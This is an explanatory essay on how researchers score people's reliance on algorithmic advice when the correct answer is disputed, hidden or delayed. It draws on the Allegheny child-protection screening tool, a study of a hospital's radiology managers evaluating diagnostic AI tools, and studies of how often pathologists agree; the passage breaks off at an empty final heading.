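# Judging reliance on algorithmic advice when outcomes are disputed, hidden or delayed

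## How reliance is scored when the right answer is known

Algorithmic advice is a prediction, score or recommendation that a computer system gives to a person who makes the final decision. For example, a loan officer sees an estimate of default risk, a doctor sees a suggested diagnosis, and a judge deciding on bail sees a risk score. A decision that departs from the advice is an override. Reliance is how far the decision follows the advice, whether or not the advice is right. It is a behaviour, so it differs from trust, an attitude that researchers usually measure with questionnaires. People can distrust a system and still follow it because they have little choice.

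Much of the evidence on reliance comes from experiments in which a participant judges a case, sees the advice, and then gives a final judgment. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, with the human as the judge. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on advice appropriately, and 20 of them used this two-step design. Four studies, some of which also used the two-step design, showed the advice from the start. That is simpler, but it leaves no record of what the person would have decided alone.

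### How far people move

For numerical judgments a common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

Suppose a participant guesses that a jar holds 40 jellybeans, the system estimates 60, and the participant settles on 55. The participant has moved 15 of the 20 beans toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it, and 0.5 means they settled halfway between their first guess and the advice. The measure is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. It goes above 1 for people who overshoot the advice and below 0 for people who move away from it.

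Questions with fixed options need a cruder measure. Researchers look at the cases where a person's first judgment differs from the system's advice and calculate the share in which the person switches to match it.

Researchers can compute both measures without knowing the right answer. The weight of advice here is 0.75 however many beans the jar holds. If it holds 58, following the advice cut the participant's error from 18 beans to 3. If it holds 42, following the advice raised the error from 2 beans to 13. Researchers need to count the beans to tell whether the participant did well to listen, so a measure of *appropriate* reliance needs an answer key, or ground truth, which is the answer that researchers treat as correct when they score advice and decisions.

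Most of the field defines appropriate reliance in terms of the correct answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common version, in which people rely appropriately when they agree with the system's correct recommendations and disagree with its incorrect ones. This is an outcome-graded standard, which judges each act of reliance by whether the advice proved right, so scoring requires knowing whether the advice was right in every case. A strategy-graded standard instead judges reliance by whether the advice could be expected to beat the person's own judgment, given what was known.

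### Four results and two ratios

When a question has two possible answers and the person and the system disagree, exactly one of them is right. The person then either switches to the system's answer or keeps their own, so there are four possible results. Max Schemmer and colleagues turned these into a scoring scheme in 2023, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains it clearly. The last column below shows the results for an imaginary participant over 100 disagreements, in which the advice is right 60 times and the participant 40 times.

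| First judgment | Advice | What the person does | Result | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct reliance on AI | 45 |
| Wrong | Right | Stays | Under-reliance | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | Stays | Correct self-reliance | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance | 30 |

Two ratios follow, one for each half of the table:

relative reliance on AI = correct reliance on AI / (correct reliance on AI + under-reliance) = 45/60 = 0.75

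relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance) = 10/40 = 0.25

A perfect score is 1 on both ratios. This participant scores 0.75 for accepting good advice and 0.25 for resisting bad advice. They switched in 45 of the 60 cases where the advice was right and in 30 of the 40 where it was wrong, the same rate of 75%. Whenever the two ratios add up to 1, as they do here, the person has shown no ability to tell good advice from bad. The participant ended up right in 55 of the 100 cases, fewer than the 60 they would have got right by always following the system.

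Both ratios exclude cases in which the first judgment matched the advice. As von Felten and colleagues point out, nobody can tell in such cases whether the person relied on the system or simply held the same view. An older method includes these cases and counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. If the imaginary participant also has 100 cases of agreement, 80 right and 20 wrong, and sticks with the first judgment in all of them, the over-reliance rate under the older method is 50 of 60 cases of wrong advice, or 83%. Among the disagreements alone it is 30 of 40, or 75%. Raees and Papangelis list another formula, which divides the same 30 cases by all 100 disagreements and gives 30%. Because the same decisions can produce such different rates, a reader comparing two papers should check the denominators first.

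Researchers have not settled on one method. Of the 22 studies in that review, ten took the older approach, ten used the two ratios, and two scored whether the system's influence on the person was helpful or harmful.

The two ratios are worth keeping separate because an intervention can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared ways of explaining advice. Explanations with examples raised relative reliance on AI compared with explanations that only listed the features behind a prediction, but they lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The intervals were wide (0.3 to 32.9% for the gain, 1.0 to 24.6% for the loss), so the size of either effect is very uncertain. Still, a designer who looked at only one ratio would add or remove examples depending on which ratio it was.

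A single overall score hides how people respond to wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026, adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 points with another. The researchers then split the trials by whether the advice was right, which is possible only when the correct answers are known. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The researchers warn against reading the overall gain as a sign that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

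### Cases with settled answers

The surest way to know the right answer is to create the cases. Von Felten and colleagues collected symptoms of the common cold, influenza and dengue fever from medical websites and used them to generate 300,000 artificial patients, assigning each one a disease. They trained two diagnostic tools on these patients, one on balanced data and one on data in which dengue was far too common. Then 46 people without special medical training worked through 60 patients with each tool.

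With the balanced tool, average relative reliance on AI was 0.55 and average relative self-reliance 0.58. With the skewed tool the figures were 0.12 and 0.75. The researchers read this as aversion: people noticed the lopsided advice and stopped listening, even when it was right. That fits the 0.12. But the same averages imply that participants gave up a correct first judgment in about a quarter of the cases where the skewed tool was wrong, roughly twice as often as they took its help when it was right. They were not only more stubborn with the skewed tool. They were also worse at choosing when to give way. (With three diseases on offer, the person and the tool can disagree and both be wrong. Those cases count in neither ratio.)

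In both conditions, exactly half of the advice shown was wrong. The tools were 82% and 73% accurate on test patients, but the researchers picked 30 correct and 30 incorrect predictions from each so that both ratios would be based on enough cases. The drawback is that participants saw a much less accurate tool than the one the researchers built.

The best-known medical test of the autumn shows how scarce the useful cases can become. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a study, published in *Science* on October 22, of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system works through a simulated case by asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis as results arrive. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New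 England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without. On a second set of more ordinary emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

The physicians worked without the system's advice, so the study measured their accuracy and the system's, but not reliance. The two accuracy rates still limit what a reliance experiment with the same cases could find. If physicians are right in 36 of 100 complex cases and the system in 83, the system must be right and the physician wrong in at least 47 cases, and the physician can be right and the system wrong in at most 17. Relative self-reliance, which measures whether a doctor can resist a bad suggestion, would be calculated from those 17 or fewer cases. A doctor who accepted every suggestion would score 83%, and few doctors who chose which suggestions to accept would be likely to beat that.

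All of this applies only to cases with an expected diagnosis. A patient whose illness was never diagnosed cannot be included, because there would be no correct answer to score against. The simulation also did not establish whether any patient would have fared better. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare the system's assessments of real patients with physicians' independent evaluations. When the two differ, the researchers will have no published case report to determine which was right.

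### When the key fails

Outside the laboratory, four problems can make it hard to score reliance against a right answer. First, the answer may be disputed. When someone asks a chatbot whether to move an ageing parent into a care home, there may be no single objectively correct answer, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes of personal and moral advice. Second, the answer may be hidden. A bank that turns down an applicant never finds out whether that applicant would have repaid, a gap in the data that researchers call selective labels. Third, the decision may change the outcome. If a school assigns a tutor to a pupil whom the software expects to fail, and the pupil passes, the forecast looks like a mistake even though it may have been sound. Fourth, the answer may come late, as when a manager learns only after several years whether a new employee was a good choice.

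Two of these failures, the hidden answer and the altered one, arise only when the decision affects the outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) calls such outcomes decision-dependent and the rest decision-independent. The number of jellybeans in a jar, the nutrients in a meal and the forest cover in a satellite image are decision-independent, because guessing doesn't change them. Bail outcomes are decision-dependent, because a defendant whom the judge keeps in jail has no chance to miss a court date, which leaves no outcome to record. Loans, medical treatment, tutoring and hiring also have decision-dependent outcomes. So do most of the systems that people worry about, since people usually ask for a prediction in order to act on it.

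Laboratory tasks lean the other way, or else pass over the difference. Guerdan and colleagues started from an earlier survey of more than a hundred experiments published between 2018 and 2021, kept those that concerned predictions, and added work from 2022 and recent preprints. That left 72 studies. In 66 of them, about 92%, the design took three things for granted:

- The recorded label is correct, in the sense that it matches what the decision-maker cares about and is not merely a proxy, a recorded outcome used in its place.
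- The person and the system have the same information about the case.
- Decisions have no effect on outcomes.

An experiment can make all three assumptions and still be sound. They are close to true for jellybeans, and one of the 66 experiments, which tested whether a short delay before the advice improves people's estimates, loses nothing by making them. But all three may be false at a bail hearing or a child-protection hotline, so the finding may not apply there.

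The six exceptions provide limited evidence. Two gave participants information that the system lacked. One of these, on house prices, removed three of eight facts about each house from the model's training data but still showed them to participants. Of the other four, one examined disagreement over which online comments are toxic, one examined selection in hiring, and two examined judicial decisions in which risk is only one consideration. No study varied the effect of decisions on outcomes, and none examined several of these problems together.

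The second assumption, that the person and the system see the same facts, distorts reliance scores more than it might seem to. If it holds, an override can only be a different reading of those facts, and a person whose overrides keep proving wrong should probably defer to the system. But a social worker who has just heard a caller's voice has information that the system's score leaves out. Guerdan and colleagues note that studies of real deployments had found apparent under-reliance that came from flawed prediction targets. They add that, as of 2023, no experiment had examined how to separate warranted scepticism about a model from plain aversion to algorithms. In both cases the person keeps their original judgement, so the four-way table can distinguish them only by using the answer key, which may itself be wrong.

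Three years later, the second review suggests that the habit persists. Most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis selected from 729 search results appeared between 2023 and 2025. They note that researchers have mostly used the measures on classification tasks with a fixed ground truth, which the output of generative AI often lacks. Twenty of the studies recruited novices, mostly crowd workers. The tasks included sorting hotel reviews, identifying birds and finding a way through a maze, and seven studies simulated the AI. Crowd workers are cheap and plentiful, and the average study had about 309 participants, which would be hard to match with radiologists. But close to half of the studies set tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise. An experienced professional's first judgment may compare better with the advice than a novice's first judgment about a bird does, so the balance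 between the two halves of the table, and the harm done by deferring to the system, could be quite different at work.

Some experiments involve serious decisions, and these need the most careful reading. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked participants to predict from short profiles whether defendants would be re-arrested or miss a court date, and whether borrowers would default. Every profile came with a recorded outcome against which predictions could be scored. Guerdan and colleagues point out that these outcomes cover only the people whom loan officers had approved or judges had released. Re-arrest records also reflect what the police did, so they miss crimes that nobody reported.

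Participants can't see errors in the recorded outcomes, and the score doesn't reflect them. Suppose a participant overrides a low-risk prediction and judges that a defendant will offend again. The defendant does, but the police never make an arrest. The override then counts as over-confidence in a wrong first judgment and under-reliance on good advice. In one version of Green and Chen's task, participants also saw the recorded outcome straight after each prediction, so this participant would have learned from a mistake in the record to follow the system more closely.

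## When the recorded outcome is not what the decision is about

A judge deciding on bail wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the court's files record only re-arrests. Re-offending is the target outcome, meaning what the decision-maker is trying to bring about, prevent or detect, and re-arrest is the proxy that stands in for it. Guerdan and colleagues put both into a causal diagram, with arrows running from causes to effects, and label the unrecorded target Y* and the recorded proxy Y.

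In the rest of the diagram, X stands for the facts that the model has, such as a patient's medical records. Z stands for facts that only the person has, such as an electrocardiogram from a few minutes ago. D is the decision. X has arrows to both the model's prediction and the person's judgement, while Z has an arrow only to the person's judgement. D often has an arrow to the outcomes, since decisions change what happens. The model predicts Y from X, but the person is trying to judge Y* from X and Z. So a disagreement may mean that one of them drew the wrong conclusion from the facts, that the person has facts the model lacks, or that the two are estimating different things.

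Guerdan and colleagues split the building of a model into measurement, where developers choose a recorded outcome Y to represent Y*, the outcome the decision is about, and prediction, where they train the model to forecast Y. Developers can test the prediction by holding back some recorded cases and counting how many the model gets right. That doesn't test the measurement, because the held-back cases also contain only Y, so a model that scores well may still predict Y* poorly.

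One health-care algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than the patient's need for it. Sick people tend to cost more, but someone who is ill and rarely gets to a doctor costs little. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues traced racial disparities in access to health resources to the use of cost as the label. A treatment programme may also raise a patient's bills while making the patient better. A doctor who correctly overrode a low score for a patient in obvious need could therefore be marked wrong if the decision were judged by the patient's bills.

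### What a wrong key does to the score

Suppose a person and a tool disagree in 100 cases, each with two possible answers. The tool is truly right in 70 of them and the person in 30. A researcher scoring the person's reliance on the tool can't see which of them was right and has only a record of outcomes.

If the tool is right in 70 of 100 cases and the record is wrong at random in 20% of all cases, the record agrees with the tool in 56 of the 70 cases where the tool is right and in 6 of the 30 where the tool is wrong. The tool then appears right in 62 cases. Random errors like these move the figure toward 50, so they make the better party look worse than it is.

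Now suppose the record shares the tool's bias, as arrest records might if the tool was trained on earlier arrests in the same heavily policed streets. Say the record matches the tool's output in 66 of the 70 cases where the tool is right and in 12 of the 30 where it is wrong, so the tool appears right in 78 cases. A person who overrode the tool in those 12 cases was right every time, but the scoring scheme counts all 12 overrides as under-reliance.

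The table shows the scores of an ideal judge, who follows the tool in the 70 cases where it is right and overrides it in the other 30.

| Answer key | Tool appears right | Ideal judge appears right | Relative reliance on AI | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 70 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random errors | 62 | 80 | 56/62 = 0.90 | 24/38 = 0.63 |
| Errors that favour the tool | 78 | 84 | 66/78 = 0.85 | 18/22 = 0.82 |

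The biased record contains fewer errors than the random one, 16 against 20, but it is more misleading. It makes perfect judgement look only 6 cases better than blindly following the tool, when the true difference is 30. Real people also make some mistaken overrides. Someone who makes all 30 correct overrides and 10 mistaken ones is actually right 90 times. If the biased record's errors are spread evenly, that person would score about 75, and their manager would conclude that they should have followed the tool every time.

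A researcher who knows the rate of random error can correct for it. With an error rate e and an apparent share a of cases in which the tool is right, the true share is (a − e) / (1 − 2e), which here gives (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.70. But applying the same formula to the biased record makes the estimate worse. That record's overall error rate is 16%, so the formula gives (0.78 − 0.16) / 0.68 = 0.91, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.78. To correct it properly, the researcher would need separate error rates for cases where the tool is right and cases where it is wrong, which can't be calculated from the record.

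### What the Allegheny tool predicts

The most closely studied example comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse. For other reports, which mostly concern neglect, hotline staff decide whether to investigate. A call screener takes the report, looks up the family's records and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Since August 2016, both the screener and the supervisor have seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

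The score runs from 1 to 20. The tool calculates it from county records, including past reports to the agency and contact with courts and jails, but does not use race. The first version predicted both a new report within two years if the county did not investigate and placement in foster care within two years if it did, and showed staff the higher of the two scores. The current version predicts only whether a judge will order a child removed from home within two years. If the score is 18 or more and the report involves a child aged 16 or under, the county investigates by default, and a supervisor must approve any override.

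The county is trying to protect children from harm, but nobody can observe the risk of future maltreatment directly. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason why developers use proxies such as foster-care placement. Removal is a decision by officials, so a child may suffer at home for years without being removed, and a court may order the removal of a child who could safely have stayed. Removal is also rare. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that only 9.2% of the neglect reports the county investigated led to a removal within three months. If investigations were judged by whether they led to removal in that time, more than nine in ten would count as mistakes, including any that got a family help in time to keep it together.

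The tool still appears to be in use. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) described it as current practice, and in July 2026 Rittenhouse and colleagues wrote about it in the present tense and called version 3, in place since July 2019, the most recent. Other agencies have dropped such tools. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) lists Illinois, Los Angeles County and, in June 2022, Oregon, though Los Angeles later began work on a new model with the team behind Allegheny's.

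### What the hotline workers were trying to judge

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours with nine call screeners and four supervisors at the county's office, watching calls come in, asking staff to think aloud as they made decisions, and interviewing them afterwards. Most of the staff wanted to know whether a child was safe now. One screener said that the risk of removal within two years sometimes had "very little to do with immediate safety".

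A supervisor complained about high scores for teenagers of 15 or 16 whose only reported problem was missing school. The supervisor attributed these scores to the family's history with other county programmes, which had no bearing on whether the child went to class. The scores may have been sound forecasts of removal over two years, but the supervisor was not judging them on that basis.

The county's managers had attributed the same behaviour to a lack of trust. In 2018 a deputy director said screeners wanted to focus on the immediate allegation, and that getting them to trust the score was "a process". The designers had chosen the two-year horizon to complement the workers' short-term view. Some workers liked the idea but didn't know how to combine a long-term forecast with a decision about today. Others thought long-term risk was the wrong basis for deciding whether to investigate.

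Some of the workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes followed a high score against their own judgement, because an analytics team tracked overrides and they feared making too many. Override counts therefore miss some of the workers' disagreement with the tool. Interviews also miss some of the tool's influence. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation, but then, while a researcher watched, switched to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score.

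This is good evidence that the workers' aims differed from what the tool was built to do. It is much weaker evidence that the workers were good at achieving their aims, since it comes from 13 people in one office and nobody checked what later happened to the children. Only seven of the 32 observed calls led to a recommendation made with the tool.

### What the overrides did to racial disparities

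If the score reflects how often public agencies have dealt with a family, and they deal more with Black families, overriding it could narrow a racial gap. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) tested this in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* by comparing the county's actual decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating only children who scored 15 or more, and all of them. The county then sent the researchers better data, which corrected an identifier that had sometimes listed one child as several and included a better marker for families with open cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with the new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, and the number of child records fell from 51,750 to 35,697.

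| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Black–white gap in investigation rates, tool alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Black–white gap in investigation rates, workers with the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Accuracy, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy, workers with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The finding about race still held in the corrected data. Following the tool alone would have sent 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children to investigation, while the workers sent 50.2% and 43.1%. The interviews suggest why the workers' gap was narrower. Six caseworkers and three supervisors thought the tool scored families too high when they had long histories with public services, and they adjusted for it. Some also allowed for bias in who gets reported, but others said they paid no attention to race, and one supervisor described the narrower gap as "not the intention,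 just the outcome".

The size of the effect is less certain. Cheng and colleagues chose the cut-off of 15 partly because it led to about as many investigations as the workers had ordered. But in the corrected data, the imaginary policy would investigate about 59% of the Black and white children, while the workers investigated about 47%. Part of the difference in gaps may therefore come from how many children each approach investigates. However, the original analysis found a smaller gap under the workers at every cut-off from 10 to 20, although 15 produced one of the largest differences. Until December 2017, a technical fault also sometimes showed the workers different scores from those in the analysis. Finally, a smaller gap is not necessarily better, because the risk to children may differ between groups.

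The corrected data reversed the order of the accuracy figures. In these figures, an investigation counted as correct if the child left home within two years or someone reported the family again within two months, and a decision not to investigate counted as correct if neither happened. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say whether the tool or the workers were more accurate, even by the tool's own targets. They also compared scoring workers on those targets to judging a player at "a game they are not actually playing". Anyone who had used the original figures to decide whether the workers overrode the tool too often would have had to change their verdict after the correction, even though the workers had done nothing differently.

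Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared decisions made before and after the tool was introduced. In 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, the Black–white gap in investigation rates started at 10.9 percentage points and fell by 3.3 points once the tool was in use. The gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, though this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Most of the change came from high-scoring reports, where investigation is the default. Across all reports, the gap in investigations fell sharply in the first year and then widened again over time. Two of the three researchers also helped to build the tool.

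The two findings are compatible. Workers with the tool may treat Black and white families more equally than the tool would alone, and more equally than workers did without it. But the findings support opposite advice to a supervisor, because the first suggests that overrides reduced disparities and the second suggests that a default which discourages overrides did so too. Stapleton and colleagues' corrected figures show little change over time (a gap of 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 after). Those figures count children, though, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues count reports, and those figures also cover a much shorter period.

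### Goals that the prediction leaves out

Even an accurate proxy can be insufficient for a decision, because the decision-maker also cares about other things. Guerdan and colleagues call these omitted payoffs. A judge deciding on bail must weigh the risk of another offence against the value of the defendant's freedom, but a risk score estimates only that risk.

A simple rule shows the effect. Suppose a hotline should investigate when

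p × B > C

where p is the predicted risk, B is the good that an investigation would do if the child is at risk, and C is the harm and expense of investigating. The tool estimates only p. With a risk of 0.5, a benefit of 10 and a cost of 3 on some common scale, the left side is 5 and the county should investigate. If the benefit is only 2, the left side is 1 and it shouldn't, even though the risk is the same.

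Cheng and colleagues saw a similar case. The tool gave a family the maximum score of 20, after many earlier reports and more than 50 uses of public behavioural health services. The caseworker wanted to override the score because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would achieve nothing. This reason did not require disputing the risk. If a court later ordered the child's removal, the override would still count as under-reliance under a standard that judges decisions by outcomes.

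Other omitted payoffs are more debatable. Kawakami and colleagues watched a supervisor decline to investigate a report with a score of 13, partly to spare overworked caseworkers. That may be a sensible use of scarce staff or a poor reason to leave a child unprotected, and more accurate prediction would not settle which. *The Devil is in the Details*, the ACLU's audit of the Allegheny tool, examines how the tool's design choices can amount to policy decisions.

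### Checking the proxy

One way to check a proxy is to train a model on it and test whether the model also predicts other proxies. Guerdan and colleagues call this outcome cross-validation. A child-protection agency might train a model on removals and test whether high scores also go with confirmed allegations, new reports and hospital visits. If the model predicts all of them well, that is some evidence that removal reflects real risk to the child. The model should also fail to predict outcomes unrelated to a child's safety. If it predicts use of public services just as well, it may be measuring poverty.

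Rittenhouse and colleagues similarly counted the county's unnecessary investigations in two ways, and both measures fell after the county began using the tool. Investigations that led to no removal within six months fell from 42.8% to 41.2% of reports involving Black children and from 37.0% to 35.6% of those involving white children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell further, from 24.8% to 20.2% for Black children and from 21.7% to 17.8% for white children. Both measures rose among abuse reports, which the county always investigates, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the fall.

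This check can fail because outcomes from the same agency may share the same bias. The county's investigators decide both whether to confirm an allegation and whether to seek a removal. In the worked example, two records that wrongly favoured the tool in the same 78 cases would agree perfectly.

Hospital records are more independent, but Moon and colleagues point out that agencies probably intervene once they consider a family high-risk, which obscures any link between scores and later injuries. The field experiment in Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2025) avoided this problem by randomly selecting the cases for which child-protection workers saw a risk score. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access to the score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries, perhaps because it freed workers to concentrate on other details of the allegations. This is the best evidence here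 that a score can help protect children, which is the real aim of the decision. But the experiment tested the effect of having access to the score, so it can't show which of the workers' overrides were right.

In 2018, after working on the Allegheny tool, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues proposed an "oracle test" that needs no data. People imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly, then list what would still worry them. Because the imagined model makes no prediction errors, most of the remaining worries must come from the choice of proxy or from goals that the proxy omits.

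If the Allegheny tool predicted perfectly which children a judge would remove within two years, hotline workers would still not know whether a child was in danger tonight or whether an investigation would help. Workers who followed the tool would miss children who suffer but are never removed, and would flag children whom a court will remove without good reason. Yet a reliance score based on removals would count every override as a mistake. If a careful worker would still override the tool in some cases, such as that of the child already in custody, then the score is measuring obedience to the proxy. This thought experiment does not show how common such cases are, and its results depend on who conducts it.

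### Telling scepticism from aversion

The Allegheny interviews seem to show both warranted scepticism and plain dislike of the tool. One screener said "I hate it" and thought the tool should have no role. Others had specific objections to particular scores, and all four supervisors said the score helped them when they were unsure. People who resist advice only where they have a reason don't fit the usual picture of algorithm aversion.

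*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports work with 19 child-protection staff in a Colorado county that was introducing a similar model, which also predicts removal within two years. Its list of obstacles to using such models separates a prediction target that people find confusing from one that is irrelevant to the decision. These problems need different remedies, and training staff to trust the score would solve neither. The paper suggests giving people more information about what a confusing target means, and retraining the model on a different target if the current one is irrelevant.

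Field data can't easily separate a warranted objection to the proxy from a general dislike of algorithms. Researchers could separate them in a laboratory, using artificial cases for which they know both the target, Y*, and the proxy, Y. They would build one tool to predict each outcome, make the tools equally accurate at their own tasks, and tell participants which one they have. Participants with a warranted objection should override the proxy tool more often than the target tool, mainly in cases where the two outcomes differ, whereas participants who simply dislike algorithms should override both tools about equally.

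## When qualified experts disagree about the answer

An arrest may be a poor guide to crime, but it is a recorded event, and many decisions have no such event to check them against. When a radiologist reports on a chest X-ray, for example, often nothing that happens later shows whether the report was right. Developers who want to test a diagnostic tool on such images ask experts to label them and count how often the tool gives the same answer. The experts' labels become the reference standard. A reference standard is the test, expert or panel whose verdict is treated as ground truth when nobody can observe the truth directly.

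Using one reader's labels is the cheapest way to turn expert opinion into an answer key. Researchers can also average several readers' estimates, ask the readers to reach a consensus, or have a panel or senior colleague decide the cases on which they disagree.

When experts disagree, a tool's score depends on which answer it is compared with. Suppose three radiologists look at an X-ray of a child's hand and put the child's bone age at 10, 10 and 13 years. A tool that answers 11 is exactly right if the reference is the average, one year off if it is the majority view, and one or two years off if it is a single radiologist's answer.

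### Five tools at one hospital

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed a radiology department as it tried to choose between keys like these. They spent 11 months of 2019 at a large American hospital they call Urbanside, where 23 managers were evaluating five imaging tools. The managers were qualified radiologists, and most still read scans every day or week. The researchers observed 31 evaluation meetings, did 22 interviews and read more than 150 articles about diagnostic AI.

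The managers began with the published accuracy figures, most of which were AUC ("area under the curve") scores. An AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen case with the disease than to one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The brain tumour tool had a similar score for how well its outlines matched an expert's. The managers then ran pilot studies, for which they had to make their own answer keys.

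| Tool | Published score | Developers' key | Hospital's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions | One of four experts, then revision by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for another | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |
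| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy results | One radiologist in most cases |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a diagnosis one year later | One radiologist in most cases |

All five pilots disappointed the managers. One called the brain tumour tool's outlines "atrocious" because they included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. Lebovitz and colleagues report the managers' reactions but not the pilots' scores, so readers can't tell how far each tool fell short.

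Some explanations concerned the tools. The brain tumour tool had learned from research-grade images that were much cleaner than the hospital's. The ultrasound tool used only two cropped pictures and no clinical information. Other explanations concerned the answer keys. Radiologists judge bone age by comparing an X-ray with a medical atlas, and different hospitals use different atlases, so the tool may have learned a standard that the local staff did not follow. For the chest tool, the managers moved an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal" because they did not want those patients at the front of the queue.

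The table also suggests an explanation for the two breast tools. Their developers had used biopsies and later diagnoses, but the hospital's key was in most cases one radiologist's opinion, which the profession regards as weaker evidence. If the mammogram tool found a cancer that the radiologist had missed, the pilot would have counted it as a false alarm. One manager said that the model had been wrong in many cases and the radiologist had been wrong in many others.

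### Answers and working methods

After the disappointing results, the managers examined their own labels. They projected one of the expert outlines of a brain tumour, saw that it was patchy, and debated at length how each of them would have drawn it. Neuroradiologists have several accepted ways to outline a tumour, which give different results. "There's no gold standard," another manager said. Nobody knew whether the radiologist's reading, which served as the standard, was right.

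Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish "know-what", the answers experts give, from "know-how", the methods they use to reach them. A label records only the answer, which may differ from the one the expert would have given at work. The mammogram tool's developers wanted people and the tool to have the same information, so they did not let the experts who labelled cases look at patients' earlier images. A radiologist who ignored earlier images in a clinic would be guilty of malpractice.

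This matters for reliance as well as accuracy. Suppose a radiologist overrides the mammogram tool because a suspicious patch looks the same as it did five years ago. The expert who made the answer key labelled the patch as suspicious without seeing the old image. The override then counts as under-reliance, although the radiologist had better evidence than the expert.

The managers still went ahead with three of the five tools. They thought the existing ways of measuring brain tumours and bone age were so unreliable that even a flawed tool might improve them. They accepted the chest tool because it only changed the order in which radiologists read the scans, so a false alarm would do little harm as long as urgent cases were not missed. For the two breast tools, they couldn't identify a benefit that justified the risk. They made all five decisions without a trustworthy accuracy figure, by considering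 how much harm an error would do and how good the alternative was.

The study is strong evidence that a tool can score well against one group of qualified experts and badly against another, and that the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the tool or the experts are at fault. It covered only one department, so it can't establish how common these problems are. Nobody tested whether the radiologists' working methods led to better diagnoses than the tools, and radiologists have a professional interest in thinking they did. The study also did not measure reliance, because it followed managers who were choosing tools, not radiologists who were deciding whether to accept a particular finding. The tools are from 2019, so an outline that takes in half the scalp is weak evidence about current systems.

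### How often pathologists agree

In a 2015 study of breast biopsies by Joann Elmore and colleagues, agreement in pathologists' diagnoses was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous (*Progress in Medicine*, 2015).

An overall agreement rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of cases. At those rates, a test set with 90 invasive cancers and 10 cases of atypia would show 91% agreement, and a set with 50 of each would show 72%.

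Pathologists also disagree with themselves. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists diagnosed the same biopsies twice, months apart. They gave the same diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts), but only 53% of cases of atypia. Different training or values can't explain why one person diagnoses the same slide differently. If pathologists match themselves little more often than they match one another, much of their disagreement about atypia probably comes from cases so borderline that almost anything could change the diagnosis.

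A consensus key hides this instability. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation* describes how researchers made one for 240 biopsy slides. Three experienced pathologists diagnosed every slide independently, then held meetings and webinars until they agreed on one of four diagnoses for each: benign, atypia, ductal carcinoma in situ or invasive cancer. In a larger study, 87 practising pathologists each read 60 of the slides. A pathologist whose answer differs from such a key may have made a mistake, or may have given the same diagnosis as a panel member who later yielded to the others.

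### What an agreement rate implies about accuracy

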